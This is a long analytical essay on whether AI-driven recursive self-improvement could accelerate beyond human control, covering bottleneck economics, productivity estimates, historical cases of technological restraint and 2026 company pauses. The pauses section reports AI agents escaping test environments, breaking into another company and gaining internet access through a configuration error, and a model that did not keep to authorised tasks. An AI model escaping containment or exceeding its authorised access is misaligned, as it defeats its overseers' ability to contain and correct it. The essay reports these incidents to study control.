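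In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that believers in an explosion have not justified their growth assumptions, and that Chalmers's defence does not overcome the case for scepticism. His reasons for expecting growth to slow include the rising difficulty of finding ideas, bottlenecks and physical limits. He is right that Good and Chalmers offer little evidence for proportionality. But rising difficulty alone does not refute them, because progress can still accelerate when β is positive, as long as λ is larger.

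Thorstad also objects that exponential growth in computing power has often brought only linear gains in performance, for example in chess. This objection is weaker than it looks because chess ratings, like the Epoch index, have an arbitrary zero, so a straight line need not mean slow growth. The more useful test is how much extra research a better system can do.

### Bottlenecks

Research effort can keep pace with technology only if AI can replace, or do without, everything else that research needs. Suppose a project takes 100 days, 80 for writing code and 20 for waiting on experiments. An AI that wrote the code instantly would make the project five times faster, cutting it to 20 days, but better coding could not shorten it further. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied the same reasoning to the economy in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017). They argued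 that growth may depend less on what people do well than on what is essential and hard to improve.

AI research is often limited by the computing power available for experiments. A thousand extra AI researchers would all need chips to test their ideas. Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that final training runs used about 10 percent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, while experiments and other development used the rest.

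How much this slows the loop depends on whether more thinking can make up for fewer experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. When it is high, a laboratory can replace most of its tests with careful reasoning, but when it is zero, research needs thinking and experiments in fixed proportions, as a bicycle needs a frame and wheels, so extra thinking is useless without more experiments.

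Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power in two ways and got opposite answers. In their basic model, the two were strong substitutes, so the feedback loop could accelerate without more chips. In their second model, which accounted for the growing size of experiments near the frontier, the elasticity was near zero. The data on research computing and wages were poor. Whitfill and Wu also co-wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which calls the findings inconclusive.

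Computing power may also limit the discoveries themselves. According to Cunningham and colleagues, a 2025 study by Hans Gundlach and others found that algorithms had improved by a factor of about 2.5 a year for very large training runs, compared with 1.5 for small ones. If some ideas help only at large scale, a company that stopped adding chips would eventually run out of useful improvements, however many researchers it had. Alternatively, researchers may have found large-scale methods because they expected to have more chips, and would otherwise have found different ones. It is hard to tell from the historical record which explanation is right, because the number of chips was growing throughout.

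A third bottleneck is work that only people can do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) presents a model of AI research with two kinds of improvement. One gets more AI research out of each chip, and the other reduces the share of tasks that still need a human. The model treats tasks as complements, so the human tasks eventually limit progress, however much AI labour is available, unless their share keeps shrinking. It leaves out shortages of computing power for training and experiments, so even a result favouring acceleration would establish only part of the case for it.

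Uneven progress can also make a short burst look like lasting acceleration. Suppose two parts of a training process each use half the computing power, and AI makes one of them a thousand times as efficient. The whole process becomes only about twice as efficient, because the other part still uses as much computing power as before. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most where it can check its results easily, and some of those areas have little room for improvement. For example, software that already uses a chip at half its maximum efficiency can become at most twice as efficient.

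Similarly, AI might become very good at improving algorithms without becoming much better at most other work. Chalmers raised an earlier version of this worry, that one ability might grow explosively without others improving along with it. Cunningham and colleagues think such a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one.

More money could relieve some of these shortages. Better models earn more revenue, which pays for more chips and data, which lead to better models. This second loop is slower because companies have to build data centres and find the electricity to run them. For now, the money comes largely from investors who expect future returns rather than from sales.

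William Nordhaus looked for signs of an economy-wide takeoff in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021). In his model, growth accelerates if information technology can readily replace ordinary labour and equipment. Productivity growth should then rise, and a growing share of income should go to capital, especially to computers and software. He concluded that a singularity was not near. His data predate the present AI boom, but the tests are still useful because an acceleration confined to AI laboratories would not pass them.

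### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues calculated how strong the AI loop would have to be to sustain itself. They put the ratio λ ÷ β at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and the number of researchers and chips had both roughly tripled every year. They also estimated that multiplying algorithmic efficiency by about 2.7 adds 6.5 points to a model's score on the Epoch index. The loop would therefore sustain itself if each extra point made research at least 15 percent more productive (1 ÷ 6.5).

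One estimate of the actual figure compares two Claude models. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. By the time of Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher, Anthropic's staff rated themselves four times as productive with Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, well below the threshold.

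Different estimates could move the result substantially in either direction. The fourfold gain is very likely too high, and a twofold gain would give only about 4 percent per point. But Cunningham and colleagues list an estimate from Anson Ho of Epoch AI that algorithms improve tenfold a year instead of threefold. If the research inputs still only tripled, the threshold would fall to about 7 percent, and the loop would already exceed it. The inputs may have grown faster too, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

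Even at 9 percent, the loop could make a large difference. A 1 percent gain in algorithmic efficiency would increase research effort by roughly 0.6 percent, which would bring a further gain of about 0.6 percent, then one of 0.3 percent, and so on. These gains add up to a bit more than 2 percent. As long as people kept adding researchers and chips, such a loop could double the pace of algorithmic progress once, and growth would then continue at the new, constant rate. A laboratory that has doubled its pace therefore hasn't necessarily crossed the threshold. But Cunningham and colleagues think the loop is getting stronger, so they do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

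### AI's share of AI research

The companies' most impressive figures are about code. Business Standard's *Recursive self-improvement explained* reports that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic added to its systems, and that engineers were adding about eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warned that such figures probably overstate the gain. If code was only one of the things holding research back, discoveries will increase less than eightfold.

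Direct tests of AI's ability to do research have given mixed results. In one Anthropic project, AI agents worked for more than 800 cumulative hours on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had made modest progress in about a week. The agents came close to solving the problem, but people had chosen it for them.

Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents less guidance in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave the central question of each of two unpublished conference papers to an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 to spend on AI use. The papers' human authors reviewed the results and, according to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*, scored them 2 and 1 out of 6 and rejected both.

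The agents read the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote up the results without help. However, they were bad at deciding which ideas deserved more time and at abandoning those that had failed. Their own automated reviews found many of the faults that the human reviewers later raised, but the agents mostly failed to fix them. Neither agent spent half its budget, and one stopped seven hours early.

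Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers may have been harsher because they knew how they had tackled the same questions themselves. Still, the failures fit the idea that human judgment remains a bottleneck. Naam also interprets OpenAI's internal data as showing that agents' progress on real work lags well behind their progress on tests, which fits this idea too.

In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. These estimates came from ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people still supervised the work. The company also said that it had found no sustained doubling of the pace of progress due to AI.

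This finding may be compatible with METR's November report, even though the report found that Anthropic's benchmark scores were rising nearly twice as fast as before. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and, according to Infobae, attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI, with a great deal of uncertainty. If the pace rose from 1 to 2, AI would account for 0.8 of the increase. Without AI the pace would have been 1.2, so AI would have multiplied it by about 1.7.

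thezvi cites lower, earlier estimates from Anthropic's technical documents for two recent models, which put the overall acceleration at 1.5 or more and then at about 1.7. The later figures include newer unreleased models, so they reflect more evidence as well as more progress. Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded from the report that Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy.

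Staff estimates were far higher than any of these. In informal polls in October, Anthropic employees who used its most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as without AI. METR considered this very weak evidence. People answered with little thought, and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up a company by the same factor, since they may still have to wait for chips or for each other.

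The critic Eryk Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, is suspicious of the report's timing because it appeared two weeks before Anthropic was due to go public at a hoped-for valuation of $1.4 trillion. Salvaggio describes the report as commissioned by Anthropic. But METR does not accept payment for its work, according to Chan and Huamani in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*, though AI companies give it free access to their models.

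Hype alone also doesn't explain Anthropic's earlier statements. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR found Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration. In a May review, METR (2026) had already judged that Anthropic did not adequately support its claim that automated research posed very little risk of catastrophe.

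Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the company's redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended them, saying the details are commercially sensitive and would help others go faster. He also promised that Anthropic would do its own analysis. Little comparable information exists about other companies. In *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) note that no frontier laboratory systematically reports how much of its research it has automated, or how many of its improvements come from AI-generated ideas.

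AI is probably speeding up AI research at Anthropic by a substantial factor, but the evidence does not show that the loop would sustain itself. thezvi writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, but a loop below the threshold could also produce a single doubling of pace. Several more years of data would help to distinguish a self-sustaining loop from one below the threshold, especially if growth in chips and staff slowed during part of that time. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop progress over the next twelve months, but it had changed its mind about bottlenecks several times during the investigation and had little confidence in this conclusion.

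People still direct the work. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic's researchers control the process and use AI mainly as an assistant, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions will soon play a larger role. Sarma and colleagues found no publicly disclosed system that sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors.

People might still control a loop that had passed the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration. That threshold concerns whether acceleration continues when people stop adding chips and researchers. It doesn't cover what happens when they switch chips off or stop using the models for research. Chalmers thought the most likely obstacle to an explosion was that people or machines would choose to prevent it or not to bring it about. His premises leave open whether people could still make that choice once machines were doing most of the research.

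## What it means to control a technology

Whether people could halt an AI research loop depends on which people are meant and what counts as halting it. A group *controls* an outcome if it can act to keep that outcome within bounds it has chosen. For example, a town that can use a sluice gate to keep its river below the top of the flood wall controls the flooding, even though it can't control the rain. The same town might not be able to keep the water a metre lower.

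### Direction, pace, stopping and reversing

People may want to set a technology's direction, set its pace, stop it or undo its effects, and they can do one of these without the others. Leaded petrol, which went on sale in Ohio in 1923, is an example. General Motors set the direction when it chose lead to stop engines from knocking, though its engineers knew that alcohol would also work. From the 1970s the US government set the pace of the phase-out by lowering the permitted amount of lead in steps. It banned leaded petrol for road vehicles from 1996, and Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021. The effects have not been undone, and lead from decades of exhaust is still in the soil beside old roads.

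Whether a technology can be controlled also depends on who is trying to control it. A driver who bought unleaded petrol still breathed everyone else's exhaust. A refiner could stop selling leaded petrol but might lose customers to its rivals. A government could ban it at home, but ending its use everywhere required action by every government in the world.

American lead emissions were *uncontrolled* for most of the time between 1923 and the 1970s, meaning that nobody was keeping them within bounds. They were still controllable, because Congress could have passed the restrictions of the 1970s decades earlier. Writers who predict a runaway often describe a technology that is uncontrolled and conclude that it is *uncontrollable*.

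It is unclear how drastic the "actions open to it" can be. A government could close every data centre on its territory within a week, at ruinous cost. If such drastic actions count, very little is uncontrollable, but a great deal is if only mildly disruptive ones count. Anyone who claims that a technology can't be stopped should therefore say what sacrifices they think people would refuse to make to stop it.

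Large groups may also fail to coordinate on something their members could do together. The audience in a burning theatre can get out safely if everyone walks, but no single person can make everyone walk. Similarly, all states together could stop almost any technology, but they have no common government to make that decision. Anyone who claims that states collectively control a technology has to explain how they would reach an agreement, check on each other and deal with violations.

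### Arguments that technology escapes control

The French sociologist Jacques Ellul argued in *The Technological Society*, first published in 1954, that people had already lost control of technology. He wrote about *technique*, by which he meant all the methods people have developed in pursuit of efficiency, from assembly lines to propaganda. Once people compare methods by efficiency, he thought, the most efficient one is chosen automatically and the person in charge merely records the result. New techniques combine with old ones and cause problems that call for still more techniques, so technique keeps growing without a plan.

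The weak point in Ellul's argument is that efficiency depends on what people want. A supersonic airliner saves time but wastes fuel, and whoever decides which of these matters is choosing a direction for the technology. Ellul also allowed that his forecast would fail if enough people recognised the threat and asserted their freedom, so by his own account people might still gain control of technique.

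Langdon Winner, an American political theorist, explained in *Autonomous Technology* (1977) how people can lose control of a technology even if no machine has a will of its own. In what he called *reverse adaptation*, they adjust their goals to suit the means they already have. For example, an electricity company builds power stations to meet demand, then advertises electric heating to create demand for its power stations. The managers' decisions have changed the company's purpose, though nobody decided to change it. Winner suggested disconnecting some systems temporarily to find out what had come to depend on them. This would be a good test of control, since a system that people dare not switch off even for a day is already very hard to stop.

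In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described control as a problem of timing, now called the Collingridge dilemma. Early on, a technology is easy to change, but people don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much else depends on it that change is slow and expensive. Leaded petrol fits the second half of the dilemma better than the first. Public health experts warned about lead in the 1920s, but their evidence was incomplete and the industry prevailed. Fifty years later, refineries and engines had been designed around leaded petrol. Collingridge advised people to prefer technologies whose mistakes are cheap to correct and to keep alternatives available. He did not conclude that control was impossible.

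The historian Thomas Hughes studied how electric power systems become hard to change. A utility acquires power stations, trained engineers, debts, regulators and customers with appliances, all of which push it to continue as before. Hughes called this *technological momentum*. As a system matures, it comes to shape people more than they shape it. But strong enough pressure can overcome this momentum, as when American car makers turned to smaller cars after the oil shocks of the 1970s.

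Control over direction also requires that another direction was available. The economist Matt Clancy outlines the arguments on both sides. An invention may get an early lead by chance and then attract most of the later research, so that a small early choice matters for decades. But there may be few really useful inventions, and people who start from different places may end up finding the same ones.

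The political scientist Allan Dafoe argued in *On Technological Determinism* (2015) that economic and military competition can force societies down a path that none of them chose, even without habit or sunk costs. Societies that refuse a technology which brings wealth or military power lose ground to those that adopt it, until they adopt it too or lose their influence. Japan's rulers kept most foreigners out for two centuries, but soon after American warships arrived in 1853, the country began building a Western-style army and industry. Dafoe thought that this pressure operates mainly at large scales and over long periods, so a single town may have a great deal of freedom even when the world as a whole has little.

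A simple game shows how this can happen. Two laboratories, A and B, each choose to go slowly or to race. In each pair of numbers, the first is how good the result is for A, and the second is how good it is for B.

| | B goes slowly | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A goes slowly | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever B does, A is better off racing (4 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0), and the same holds for B. So both race and get 1, although both would have preferred 3. Neither laboratory controls the outcome, even though each fully controls its own pace. A government could make holding back the better choice by fining each racer 2 points, because racing would then bring 2 instead of 3, or −1 instead of 0.

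The answer also changes if racing is dangerous for the laboratory that races. Suppose that racing alone is worth 2 instead of 4. Then each laboratory prefers to go slowly as long as it trusts the other to do the same, and reliable inspections might be enough without fines. Much of the disagreement about whether AI companies can slow down is about which of these situations they are in.

The computer scientist Jaron Lanier rejects the idea of autonomous technology. In a 2013 talk he said that technology isn't creating itself, and that believing in human agency makes possible an economy in which people invent their own lives. That is a reason to want people to have control, but it isn't evidence that they have it. People can together create something that none of them can stop alone, as drivers do in a traffic jam. Lanier's point is still a useful reply to executives who call a development unstoppable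 while funding it.

### The Industrial Revolution as an earlier singularity

If Ellul was right, people lost control of technology long before anyone built a computer. In *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone*, the statistician Cosma Shalizi (2010) argued that the singularity has already happened. He identified it with the Industrial Revolution and said it was over by the end of 1918. By then, he argued, technology had grown exponentially and unpredictably and had transformed human life. It had also produced markets and bureaucracies, which he described as vast, inhuman systems for processing information that kept expanding and treated people as expendable.

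Shalizi called this a "semi-crank pet notion", but economists and historians have taken it up. Mason wrote in *The Singularity Is Over* that Shalizi had it exactly right. DeLong also cites Shalizi but dates the transformation from 1750 to 2010, ending it nearly a century later than Shalizi does.

The argument is a problem for the common definition of the singularity. If nobody controlled industrialisation, then "beyond human control" describes the last two centuries as well as it describes the future, and the prediction adds nothing new. This loss of control also did not require rapid growth, since world output grew by less than 1 percent a year for much of the period.

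Nobody directed industrialisation as a whole, but people controlled many parts of it. In 1833 the British Parliament banned children under nine from most textile mills and appointed inspectors. In 1863 it required alkali works to capture 95 percent of the acid gas that had been destroying nearby crops and trees. These limits were largely enforced. Other people had no such power. Handloom weavers could not prevent the loss of their livelihoods to power looms, and colonised peoples had little say in how industrialisation affected them.

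No government has been able to plan the future of technology, so that failure alone would not be new. For "uncontrollable" to describe something new, the people who make the prediction have to name a form of control that existed before and explain why it would disappear. One possible reason is that a capable machine might work against attempts to control it. The furnaces in alkali works could not do this, though their owners could lobby against inspectors or lie to them. Vinge's prisoner, who talks its way out of house arrest, illustrates the problem.

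### When people have held a technology back

People have deliberately restrained technologies more successfully than a reader of Ellul would expect, although the best-known cases differ in what people were trying to control.

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genes from different organisms. They feared giving bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics, and spreading DNA from tumour viruses. As far as anyone knows, scientists complied. In February 1975 about 140 of them met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work, with safety measures matched to the risk. The US National Institutes of Health issued formal guidelines in 1976, and by 1978 bacteria were making human insulin. The NIH began relaxing the guidelines a few years after issuing them, when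 the feared accidents had not happened.

A small profession controlled the pace of its research for several months without trying to stop the technology. In 2008 Berg recalled that most of these researchers had worked for public institutions and could speak freely, which was no longer true once biotechnology became an industry.

The US Congress ended funding for a supersonic airliner in March 1971, after eight years of work and before Boeing had finished a prototype. Opponents objected to the cost, the noise and possible damage to the atmosphere. Britain and France went on to build Concorde, which carried passengers from 1976 to 2003, but only 14 of the aircraft entered airline service. The case shows that a country does not always build what its rivals are building. It is weak evidence of restraint under competition, though, because the aircraft made little economic sense and the US lost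 almost nothing by dropping out.

Human reproductive cloning became a practical worry in 1997, when Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep. Many countries banned it, and in 2005 the UN General Assembly adopted a nonbinding declaration against it. In 2018 Chinese scientists reported the first monkeys cloned by Dolly's method, but there is still no verified birth of a human clone. It is unclear how much of this is due to the bans, since few people want a clone and the monkey experiments needed dozens of embryos for two healthy births.

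The phase-out of ozone-depleting chemicals is the best example of all states controlling a technology together. Chemists warned in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons, used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone layer. The United States banned them in most sprays in 1978. After British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol in 1987, and every member of the United Nations eventually joined. They have phased out about 99 percent of the controlled substances. In 2018 scientists detected new emissions of one banned chemical. Other researchers traced them largely to eastern China, and the emissions fell again within a few years.

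The Montreal Protocol had several advantages in controlling the chemicals that deplete the ozone layer. Few companies made them, substitutes were available or within reach, members restricted trade with countries outside the treaty, and anyone with the right instruments could detect cheating by measuring the air. Even so, governments could only stop the emissions. The ozone layer recovers through slow natural processes, and scientists expect the hole over Antarctica to last until about 2066.

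Matthijs Maas, a researcher on AI governance, collected many more cases in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), including radiological weapons, nuclear-powered aircraft and a Soviet computer network. States abandoned most of the roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they undertook or considered. Maas counted about 160 candidates in all, many of which still needed proper investigation.

The research group AI Impacts used a narrower definition in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*. A case counts only if somebody could expect to gain a lot from a technology and held back because of harm to others. The researchers looked for cases by brainstorming, asking people and searching the literature. Their list, *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, includes three cases they investigated in detail: nuclear power in some countries, geoengineering (large-scale intervention in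 the climate) and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. Ozone-depleting chemicals and human genetic engineering appear only among the plausible cases that the project had not investigated.

Both collections started from instances of restraint, so neither measures how often restraint succeeds. Maas pointed to an opposite bias in the historical record, which probably makes restraint look rarer than it was because people remember finished weapons better than cancelled projects. It is hard to say which bias is larger. The motives for restraint are also uncertain. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars to buyers who thought petrol cars were more masculine, but poor batteries are a simpler explanation.

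Rick Korzekwa, drawing on the three detailed cases in AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, thought social norms worked best when backed by enforceable rules. Regulators are blamed for disasters but get little credit for benefits, so they are cautious even when caution costs billions. Restrictions on use can also slow development, because builders get less practice. But his main doubt was whether anyone had been strongly tempted to pursue these technologies. Geoengineering might be worth trillions of dollars a year to the world, but no company could collect most of that money, whereas AI companies expect to collect much of the value they create.

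Several attempts at restraint clearly failed:

- In 1899, states meeting at The Hague agreed not to use shells designed to spread poison gas. Germany released chlorine from cylinders at Ypres in 1915, and both sides were soon using gas in large quantities.
- In early 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard asked colleagues to keep quiet about the neutrons that uranium gives off when it splits, since these might make a bomb possible. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published anyway.
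- The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty against biological weapons and then secretly expanded its programme.
- In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of gene-edited babies, three years after an international summit had called such work irresponsible. A court sent him to prison, and there has been no rush to copy him.

A single defector was enough to defeat Szilard's plan, because physics can't be made secret again once it is published. He Jiankui also broke the norm, but his experiment affected only a few children, and other governments could still enforce their bans. If one powerful AI system could endanger the whole world, as Korzekwa noted, a success rate good enough for nuclear power would not be good enough for AI.

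Maas found that AI lacks several features that had made other technologies easier to restrain, such as a long and expensive development path with nothing to sell along the way. AI development is also hard to check from outside, because a data centre training an AI model may look just like one running a search engine, whereas inspectors can recognise a half-built nuclear reactor.

### The pauses of 2026

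In 2026 AI companies repeatedly held back their own work. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes how the company paused part of its training for two weeks in August after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. The company paused again in September, when a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. It resumed training its most capable models on 1 October, eleven days after stopping, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

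OpenAI had tested its defences by having teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, escaped, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired these weaknesses and said it had found no escape route that agents could easily use while hiding from its monitors. It did not announce that training had resumed until 23 October. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* reports that METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, had said the day before that they had found several more vulnerabilities.

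Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably kept to its authorised tasks in internal tests. By late November, OpenAI had released the next version, Astra 6.2, according to thezvi's *AI #196*.

Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks in August. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had also delayed pretraining, the long and expensive first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that he wanted time to improve security and alignment, and would extend the delay if he was not satisfied by January. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers moved from improving the models' abilities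 to safety and security, but smaller-scale research continued.

These episodes are good evidence that a company can still pause and restart its own training when it chooses. No published account suggests that a model prevented a pause, although agents had escaped the environments meant to contain them. OpenAI could still decide whether to train its agents, even though it had lost control of what some of them did.

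Outsiders have few ways to verify such pauses. The critical blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date for pretraining, and that Anthropic alone decides when it is satisfied. The company had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in its stock-market prospectus in October. The post accepts that Anthropic probably delayed something, since a false statement in the prospectus would carry legal risk. But Anthropic kept releasing products, including two new models ten days before its shares went on sale.

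The effect on overall progress was probably small. If time horizons double every 89 days, as METR estimates, a complete six-week stop would make a model's time horizon about 28 percent shorter on any later date than it would otherwise have been, and an eleven-day stop would make it about 8 percent shorter. A single delay postpones later progress, but growth then continues at the same rate, so controlling the pace requires something that slows every step.

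Anthropic is trying one such measure on a small scale. After training any model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model for research into more capable ones (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Its CEO, Amodei, wants a law that would make all frontier companies wait, at first for about 60 to 90 days. If each generation of models had to help build the next, a 60-day wait would allow at most six generations a year, however fast the machines worked. The limit would be looser in practice, because older models could continue the research and safety work would be exempt. *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that Anthropic decides what counts as safety research and what counts as capabilities research, when many projects could plausibly be either.

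### Control by all companies and all states

Many people who build frontier AI systems doubt that any one company or country can control the overall pace of development. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which describes a real risk that capabilities will accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". *Pacing the Frontier* says that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to pace all of them. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

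In September, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies had to slow the improvement of their models so that safety work could keep up. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* sets out his plan: outside evaluators with access similar to employees', then coordination among companies in democratic countries, then agreements with authoritarian governments. He thought even an extra year or two would greatly reduce the danger. He has consistently rejected a complete halt, which he calls "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

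OpenAI's Sam Altman backed the September plan and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk also supported it but doubted that research would slow, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. He suggested that companies could keep new capabilities from the public instead. That would limit misuse by customers, but it would not slow the feedback loop if the companies kept using the unreleased models for their own research.

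On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also proposed a flexible limit on how much more intelligent than people an AI system may become. The limit would rise as companies proved that they could handle the risks. OpenAI suggested tracking progress with *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text, though its chief scientist admitted that laboratories calculate it differently. UA.News notes that the proposal leaves out what governments should do and what would happen to a company that broke the limit. In the game above, the proposal might help two laboratories that each want to go slowly, but it has no penalty for one that prefers to race.

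Competition law is another obstacle, because rivals who agree to slow down together may be forming an illegal cartel. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether such an agreement would be lawful. A government could remove this obstacle by ordering the slowdown itself, and the public would then not have to rely on the companies' goodwill. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial races make the risks worse. He observes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for slowing it, and doubts that the industry should police itself.

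thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, sees a conflict within Anthropic's own strategy. The company races to build superintelligence so that it can set an example of responsible practice, and in doing so encourages others to race. Amodei replies to the general worry in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* by denying that AI has a fixed probability of disaster. The risks depend on how carefully developers train and examine their models, he argues, and on whether they hold back when something looks wrong. He may well be right, but the choices of one careful developer do not determine what the others will do.

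Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump refused to slow down, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". China's *Global Times* called Amodei's plan an attempt to preserve an American monopoly. These refusals leave the worldwide pace uncontrolled, but they don't show that it is uncontrollable, because neither government has tried to control it and failed. The companies' pauses don't settle the question either, since each company was deciding only about its own computers.

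How much a single government could achieve depends largely on whether foreign competitors would overtake its companies. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese laboratories are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and methods. If American companies slowed down, Chinese laboratories would have less to copy and would probably slow down somewhat too. These are rough estimates, and the advantage would shrink as Chinese laboratories depended less on American work. But if they are roughly right, the United States could slow progress at the frontier for a while without China's agreement, and the pressure to race is weaker than the employees who signed the July statement believed.

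## How speed affects the ability to control

People can often control a slower technology more easily than a faster one, as proposals to pace AI assume. But slowing a technology down doesn't put anyone in charge of it, and some very fast projects stay under control throughout.

### Fast and slow cases

Covid-19 vaccine development was fast and controlled. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and Britain authorised a vaccine that had passed a large trial that December. The mumps vaccine, which held the previous record, had taken about four years. Companies saved much of the time by overlapping the stages of testing and by building factories before they had results. This put money at risk, but they could still stop the trials. When a volunteer in AstraZeneca's trial fell ill in September, the company paused the trial worldwide and restarted it in each country only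 after that country's regulator agreed.

The Slammer worm, a program that copied itself across the internet on 25 January 2003, spread too fast for human response to be effective, according to *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003). The same researchers found in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (2003) that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds at first, and that the worm infected more than 90 percent of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. Its growth slowed after about three minutes because parts of the network had no capacity left for the traffic it produced, not because anyone had brought it under control. However, administrators could have prevented the outbreak by installing a patch that Microsoft had released six months earlier.

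Carbon dioxide in the atmosphere has risen slowly, by less than half a percent a year, from about 315 parts per million in 1958 to about 425 in 2024. Scientists measured the rise throughout, and in 1992 governments set a goal of stabilising the concentration, but it is still rising. Governments have had decades to respond, so their failure has more to do with cost and coordination than with the speed of the rise.

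The lean of the Tower of Pisa grew slowly, and engineers brought it under control. The lean pressed the soil harder on the low side, which made the tower lean further. By 1990, when Italy closed the tower to visitors, the top was moving by about a millimetre a year. Engineers removed soil from beneath the high side, and by 2001 they had moved the top back nearly half a metre.

Speed still matters, because every response takes time. A two-week review may be fast enough for an illness in a clinical trial, but that would be far too slow to stop a computer worm.

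### Why people can steer a nuclear reactor

A nuclear reactor shows how the ability to control growth depends on its speed. When a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, the nucleus releases two or three new neutrons, some of which split other nuclei. The *multiplication factor*, k, is the ratio of neutrons in one generation to neutrons in the previous one. The reaction grows exponentially if k is above 1, stays level at 1 and dies out below 1.

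The first reactor, Chicago Pile-1, was a stack of graphite and uranium that started up on 2 December 1942. In *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction* (1952), the physicist Enrico Fermi put its k at about 1.0006 with all the neutron-absorbing strips removed, so each generation of neutrons was 0.06 percent larger than the last. Doubling at that rate takes about 1,155 generations (ln 2 ÷ ln 1.0006).

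If all the neutrons appeared at the moment of fission, a generation in a graphite reactor would last roughly a thousandth of a second, and the power would double in about 1.2 seconds. In a water-cooled reactor, where a generation would last a ten-thousandth of a second or less, the same k would double the power in about a tenth of a second, too fast for any operator to control by hand.

But about 0.65 percent of the neutrons appear late. Fragments of the split nuclei release them after an average of about 13 seconds. The other neutrons, called prompt neutrons, can't sustain the reaction alone at this value of k, because 1.0006 × 0.9935 is only 0.994. Growth therefore has to wait for the delayed neutrons, which raise the average generation time to nearly 0.09 seconds:

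0.9935 × 0.001 + 0.0065 × 13 ≈ 0.086 seconds

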